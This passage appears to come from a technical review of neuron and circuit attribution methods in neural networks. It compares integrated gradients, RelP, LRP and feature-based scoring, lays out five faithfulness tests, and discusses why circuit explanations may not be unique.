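A random ranking scores about 0.25. Integrated gradients works much better with ten steps than with five, and thirty steps bring no further gain. Conductance does no better than integrated gradients with the same number of passes.

RelP's low score conflicts with the earlier paper on sparse circuits, where Arora and colleagues reported that RelP was the best attribution method on this benchmark. RelP may score low partly because it treats attention weights as constants, so a component gets no credit for changing which tokens a later head attends to. AttnLRP, a related relevance method, does give this credit. For GPT-2 on the task with two names, RelP scored 0.25, no better than chance, while a version that let gradients through the attention weights scored 1.41. Across all tasks, though, that version averaged only 0.85.

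Exact activation patching also trailed MAttr on the test set, by 0.92, compared with 0.77 for integrated gradients with ten steps. Like other methods that remove one component at a time, it misses how components compensate for or depend on each other. An estimate can therefore closely match activation patching, as RelP's does for MLP outputs, and still be a poor guide to which components belong together in a circuit.

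Arora and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in the benchmark's measure. Its target, a difference between logits, has no upper limit. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, so an average of 5.6 means the circuits favor the correct answer far more strongly than the model does. MAttr trains its scores to maximize this difference, which gives it an advantage over methods that estimate effects in the intact model.

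Their alternative measure counts how often the circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On that measure, MAttr sometimes scored higher than integrated gradients and sometimes slightly lower. MAttr works well for finding a small set of components that can perform a task. Its scores only rank components, so they do not show how large a component's effect is in the intact model.

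### Neurons or learned features?

Some researchers doubt that neurons are the right thing to score. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) describes the main objection, which is that a single neuron may respond to a mixture of unrelated patterns (superposition). A high score for such a neuron would show that it matters, but not which pattern was responsible.

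The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. Researchers hope that each feature represents one pattern. The patching and gradient formulas work the same way for features as for neurons.

Circuits made of features can be much smaller than circuits made of neurons. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of the performance on subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. Removing a few features from the circuit hurt performance as much as removing hundreds of neurons.

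Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons have used the wrong numbers as neurons. Earlier work scored the MLP's output, where each number is a mixture of all the block's neurons. Scoring the activations before they are mixed gave circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama-3.1-8B. When RelP was also used, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement, and circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of features. The Pythia experiment followed the earlier setup, so its figure of 1,500 neurons is probably too high.

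Features also have a drawback that neurons do not. An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, so circuits made of features need an extra term for the error. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, which means the features leave out part of what the model uses. Mueller and colleagues found that features were no better than the raw activations for locating specific variables inside a model, such as an intermediate result.

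The case for neurons is strongest for simple, frequent patterns, such as subject–verb agreement. The groups found by Shilov and colleagues also mostly handle such patterns. These groups explained part of the model's computation on only about a tenth of prompts, although the search could have missed other groups.

Neurons are the better starting point for most scoring, because they are part of the model and need no additional training or error term. Learned features are worth the extra work when the important neurons are too numerous or respond to unrelated things. A fair comparison should use the activations inside the MLP, score neurons and features with the same method, and count the error terms as part of the feature circuit.

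## Testing whether the scores are faithful

The most direct way to test a score is to change the part it describes. But the result of a single removal is weak evidence, because almost any large removal damages a network, and redundant parts can hide each other's effects. The five tests below, run in order, rule out the most common ways a poor ranking can look good. Two quick checks should come first. Rescaling a neuron should not change its score, and two halves of the data should produce similar rankings, at least for groups.

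### Five tests in order

Before starting, the tester chooses the target, the replacement for removed parts and the number of parts to test. The tester also sets aside examples that were not used to compute the scores.

1. **Necessity.** Remove all the top-scored parts at once and measure how far performance falls.
2. **Sufficiency.** Keep the top-scored parts, replace all the others, and measure the share of performance recovered.
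3. **Matched controls.** Repeat both tests with random parts, taking as many from each layer as the top-scored set contains.
4. **Specificity.** Remove the top-scored parts and measure performance on unrelated tasks.
5. **Repetition.** Repeat the tests on fresh examples and with a different stand-in.

The share of performance recovered by a set of parts S is the ratio that Arora and colleagues used to measure a circuit's faithfulness:

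R(S) = [m(S) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

where m(S) is the performance when only the parts in S work normally, m(all) is that of the intact network, and m(none) is that of a network with every part replaced. Suppose the intact network answers 90% of questions correctly, the fully replaced one 25%, and the one with only S working 77%. The share recovered is then 52/65, or 80%.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
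|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The network depends on these parts as a group | The parts don't matter, or others can take over from them |
| Sufficiency | The parts can produce the result without the others | A needed part is missing, or the stand-ins disrupt the rest |
| Matched controls | The score picked out particular parts | Any parts from the same layers would have done as well |
| Specificity | The parts mainly serve this task | The parts do general work, or their removal breaks the network |
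| Repetition | The result holds beyond one sample and one stand-in | The result depends on the sample or the stand-in |

### Common mistakes

The necessity test should remove parts together, because removing them one at a time can miss parts that matter. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, using the sentences about Mary and John. Cutting any one of three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%.

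The target in the sufficiency test is exactly 100%, so a higher score is also an error. For example, keeping only h1 in the example network at (1, 1, 1) gives y = 3 instead of 1, a score of 300%. Averages can hide such errors, since 300% on one example and −100% on another average to 100%. It therefore helps to report how often the reduced network gives the same answer as the full one.

A test of selected connections should keep only those connections. Many evaluations instead keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. Makou, Niu and colleagues found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

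Matched controls need enough random sets, because a ranking no better than chance beats all r of them with probability 1/(r + 1). The chance of a false pass is one in four with three sets and one in twenty with 19.

For specificity, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the following gap for a task A:

gap = (drop on A after removing A's parts) − (average drop on A after removing other tasks' parts)

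A large gap for a single task can be misleading, because removing parts whose loss ruins the whole model also produces one. Averaging the gap over all tasks solves this problem, because the result also equals the average damage that removing each set does to its own task minus the average damage it does to the others.

Yavuz found that the neurons that could change the *Lion King* answer, and similar groups for other questions, had little effect when reused on different questions. But a related control, which copied in activations from an unrelated question, also reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 85–92%. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the answer, regardless of what the new activations contained.

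The second stand-in matters because it can reverse a comparison between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on 14 tasks and checked whether the circuit with the better sufficiency score also matched the model's answers better on new prompts. In a task about completing dates, the circuit with the better score did worse on new prompts in 4.4% of pairs with resampled stand-ins, 6.2% with means and 53.4% with zeros. These results are biased toward resampling because the check on new prompts also used resampled stand-ins. Even so, scores computed with zeros picked the worse circuit more than half the time, so they are no use for choosing between circuits in this task.

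### An audit of five language models

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested several scores on five language models with 1 to 12 billion weights. They scored rows of weights, where each row produces one output number of an attention or MLP layer. They then set either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked rows to zero, without retraining, and measured perplexity. If a score is good, zeroing the lowest-ranked rows should raise perplexity only a little, and zeroing the highest-ranked rows should raise it a lot.

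In all five models, integrated gradients and LRP were much better than activation or weight magnitude at finding dispensable rows. The table shows the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B after removing 30% of its rows. The last column compares rankings computed from 8 and from 128 text samples.

| Score | Lowest-ranked rows removed | Highest-ranked rows removed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 0.994 |
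| Weight size × input size | 360,083 | 976,078 | 0.9998 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 0.965 |
| LRP | 830.4 | 8,320,000 | 0.913 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 0.945 |

The two scores with the most repeatable rankings were the worst at finding dispensable rows. A score can therefore produce the same wrong ranking every time, so checking repeatability cannot replace a removal test.

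The lowest-ranked rows are only relatively dispensable. With the 30% of rows ranked lowest by the combined score removed, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39% on eight standard tests and Gemma-3-12B averaged 50%. A model reduced to guessing would average about 28%.

Eswar and colleagues summarize each score by subtracting the first perplexity in the table from the second, but the two perplexities are more informative separately. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so any perplexity above that is worse than guessing at random, and differences between perplexities in that range mean little. LRP is the best score in the table when judged by the difference, although removing its lowest-ranked rows did over eight times as much damage as removing those of integrated gradients.

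LRP also looks worse when compared with matched controls. Eswar and colleagues removed random rows from Llama-3.1-8B, taking as many from each layer as the method being tested had. In the control for integrated gradients, perplexity rose to 1,301, far above the 97.8 for the rows that integrated gradients chose. In the control for LRP, it rose to 459, which is better than the 830 for the rows that LRP chose. On this model, LRP's advantage over activation and magnitude seems to come from choosing the right layers rather than the right rows within them.

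A second experiment used the scores to choose a small share of rows to set to zero so that chat models would refuse more harmful requests. Both integrated gradients and LRP found rows that increased refusals in all four models tested, but their top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3–6%, where two random lists would overlap by about 0.5%. For LRP on one model, zeroing random rows from the same layers had much less effect, so the choice of rows mattered in that case.

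The edit was less successful at changing only the targeted behavior. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by 22 to 34 percentage points in the two categories of request where the edit worked best. Eswar and colleagues do not claim that the chosen rows are necessary for the behavior, and the small overlap suggests that no particular set of rows is.

### Neurons across examples and tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers ranked all the MLP neurons with EAP-IG or RelP. A task's circuit consisted of the neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. The researchers built circuits of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) in the same way, and tested both kinds of circuit on 200 new examples per task.

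| Median or average result | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's list that is in the task's circuit | 3.9% | 4.5% | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 29.4 | 26.8 | 0.7 | 5.4 |

The important components were nearly the same for every example, but also for every task. Removing another task's components did about as much damage as removing the task's own. By contrast, few important neurons recurred from one example to the next, but those that did mattered mainly for their own task.

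The consistency of neurons is low partly because the lists are long. The top 10% contains at least 22,900 neurons, and if only a few hundred of them matter much to the task, the rest can vary from example to example. Consistency stayed low for lists of every length from 1% to 30%, but even 1% is over 2,000 neurons. The result shows that long lists of neurons describe a task poorly, but it doesn't show that a model uses different neurons for every sum.

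The researchers measured necessity as

necessity = [accuracy with a random set removed − accuracy with the circuit removed] / intact accuracy

The random set had the same size and the same mix of component types. Neuron circuits averaged about 51%, more than component circuits. Two results limit this finding:

- The neuron circuit for the task with two names had almost no effect on accuracy. A high score on most examples therefore does not guarantee necessity.
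- Necessity was low for true-or-false logic, but the formula makes a high value unlikely there. Gemma 2 2B was right 64% of the time, so falling to a coin toss would give only 14/64, or 22%. Subtracting the accuracy of guessing from the denominator would fix this.

The random sets also did not match the circuits layer by layer, so some of the measured necessity may come from which layers the circuits are in, as it apparently did for LRP in the other audit.

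Using means instead of zeros as replacement values hardly changed the conclusions. Across models and tasks, the two sets of necessity values for neurons had correlations of at least 0.94, and the specificity gaps at least 0.85. Yavuz's capital-city neurons, by contrast, mattered when set to zero but not when set to their mean, probably because Yavuz selected neurons differently. EAP-IG and RelP multiply by the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts, so a neuron with a constant activation scores zero. Yavuz selected neurons by the effect of setting them to zero, which favors neurons with a large constant activation.

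### Why there may be no single explanation

Passing every test does not make a set of parts the only explanation of a behavior. The argument has four steps:

1. The tests accept any set of parts whose removal and retention have the right effects.
2. A trained network can contain several such sets with little in common.
3. Which set comes out on top depends on the scoring method, the examples and the stand-in.
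4. Choosing the smallest set does not settle the matter, because several sets may be equally small, or nearly so.

A high-scoring set therefore explains the behavior, but it may not be the only set that does. The redundant pair is a minimal example, since keeping either a or b alone recovers 100% of y.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed that trained networks can have many more such sets. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each could be interpreted as 536 different arrangements of logic gates.

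Many of the 85 explanations probably differ only by a connection that hardly matters, so fewer are truly different. But the median number of explanations rose from 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for those with five. The number fell when one network had to learn up to four functions at once, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

It is impossible to list every set of connections that can do a task in a language model, but finding two different sets is enough to show that the solution isn't unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 for two sets of connections between components that could each complete the sentences about Mary and John. Both sets had 100% accuracy, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289. They shared only 96 connections, which is 4.1% of the two sets combined and about twice the overlap expected by chance.

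However, by intersecting many such sets, the researchers found 11 shared connections that were over 90% accurate by themselves. An overlap percentage can hide a small, important core like this because it counts every connection equally. But circuits could still work without the core's three main connections, as Chen and colleagues found when they searched separately for each order of the names.

There is plenty of evidence that results depend on the method, but it is harder to interpret. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the neuron circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task overlapped by only 16%. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated EAP-IG on 100 random resamples of the same data, and the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. They note that non-uniqueness would produce such differences, but so could too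 little data or errors in the gradient estimate.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices at once, including the stand-in, the measure of success and the sample of prompts, using only settings from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit for the task with two names in GPT-2 small, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common description, which fit 41% of circuits, was that the behavior occurs mainly in early layers. The next most common, which fit 28%, was that it occurs in late layers.

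The 4% figure exaggerates the disagreement because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A 10-connection circuit overlaps with a 10,000-connection circuit by only 0.1%, even if the larger contains the smaller. The smallest circuits were also right only about half the time, so they hardly count as explanations. When circuit size was held fixed and the descriptions named only the layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed. This figure is fairer, but still too high for a description that someone has to rely on.

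Mahale also argues that the circuits work differently, because they succeed on different examples. Agreement beyond chance was almost zero at every size. But when two circuits are each right 95% of the time, this measure depends almost entirely on whether their few mistakes coincide, so the near-zero agreement is weak evidence that the larger circuits compute their answers in different ways.

Makou and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that the circuits they found were varying samples of one mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a sequence-copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections but worked about as well on words of other frequencies. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Both results can be correct, because Makou and colleagues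 changed only the words, while Mahale changed the method.

A common reply to the argument is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network, and Eswar and colleagues point out that pruning and editing only need a set that works, even if other sets would work too. This is right for those purposes, since someone who wants to delete half a network can delete any half that the network works without.

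The reply does not help someone who needs to know that a behavior is gone, since a second set may still produce it after the first is removed. Nor does it help someone claiming that a network does *not* use some information. In both cases, it is better to keep searching after finding one set, as Chen, Jin and colleagues did, and to report which parts recur across sets.

Once the network, input, target and stand-in are fixed, the effect of removing h2 has one correct value, which anyone can check. The ambiguity arises when we use a list of these effects to explain how the network works.

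### Circular tests

A test is circular if it judges a score by the same operation that defines it. For instance, scores computed by setting single neurons to zero perfectly predict the effects of setting single neurons to zero. That result confirms that the program works, but not that the scores measure anything more general. Partial circularity is more common. The 2018 correlations, for example, came from removing one filter at a time, which favored gradient × activation over conductance.

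Fresh data do not solve this problem. The capital-city neurons, which Yavuz had selected by setting them to zero, passed several tests that also used zero:

- Removing them lowered the preference for the right answer by 24% on ten new questions, almost as much as on the original ones.
- The effects of single neurons added up almost exactly to those of groups.
- Rephrasing the questions left the ranking of the groups' effects nearly unchanged.

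Only the switch to activations from other questions revealed that the neurons carried a nearly constant signal.

Scores are better tested with a different operation from the one that produced them. Scores computed by replacing values with zero can be tested with resampled values, scores for single neurons can be tested on groups, and scores computed by removal can be tested by increasing the activation instead. Scores can also be checked without removing anything, by using networks built with a known mechanism or simulated data with known importance.

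Circularity is harmless if the test matches the intended use of the scores, such as deleting neurons by setting them to zero. It is a problem when a test that sets neurons to zero is the only evidence for a claim about what those neurons represent.

### Small changes to the input

In 2017, Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* that imperceptible changes to a picture could greatly alter its pixel scores without changing the predicted label. A small input change can also alter the gradient in the example network, where the neuron h2 is just off at (1, 1, 0.66) and just on at (1, 1, 0.67).

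| | x3 = 0.66 | x3 = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Output y | 3 | 2.98 |
| Gradient for x3 | 0 | −6 |
| Effect of h2, by removal | 0 | −0.02 |

The gradient jumps although the output barely changes. The removal score of h2 also barely changes, because the neuron's activation is still close to zero. Removal scores for neurons therefore avoid this fault, as does gradient × activation in this example.

Later studies of scores inside language models have mostly tested ordinary rewording rather than changes designed to do the most harm. Their results depend on what the researchers held fixed. When Yavuz rephrased a two-step question but kept the same 12 neurons, the effects of the 4,095 possible groups of those neurons had rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 with the original effects. Part of this correlation arises because larger groups tend to have larger effects however the question is worded.

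Selecting the parts again gives less stable results. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits computed from paraphrased prompts overlapped by 80% on average. When Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the names in the sentences about Mary and John, attribution patching selected noticeably different connections for the same task.

Importance scores vary between prompts partly because the connections' actual effects vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that it typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. When they used attribution patching, which estimates these effects from gradients, the variation often exceeded the average, so the estimate had added noise. Averaging over more prompts makes a global ranking more stable, but a connection's importance will still differ from prompt to prompt.
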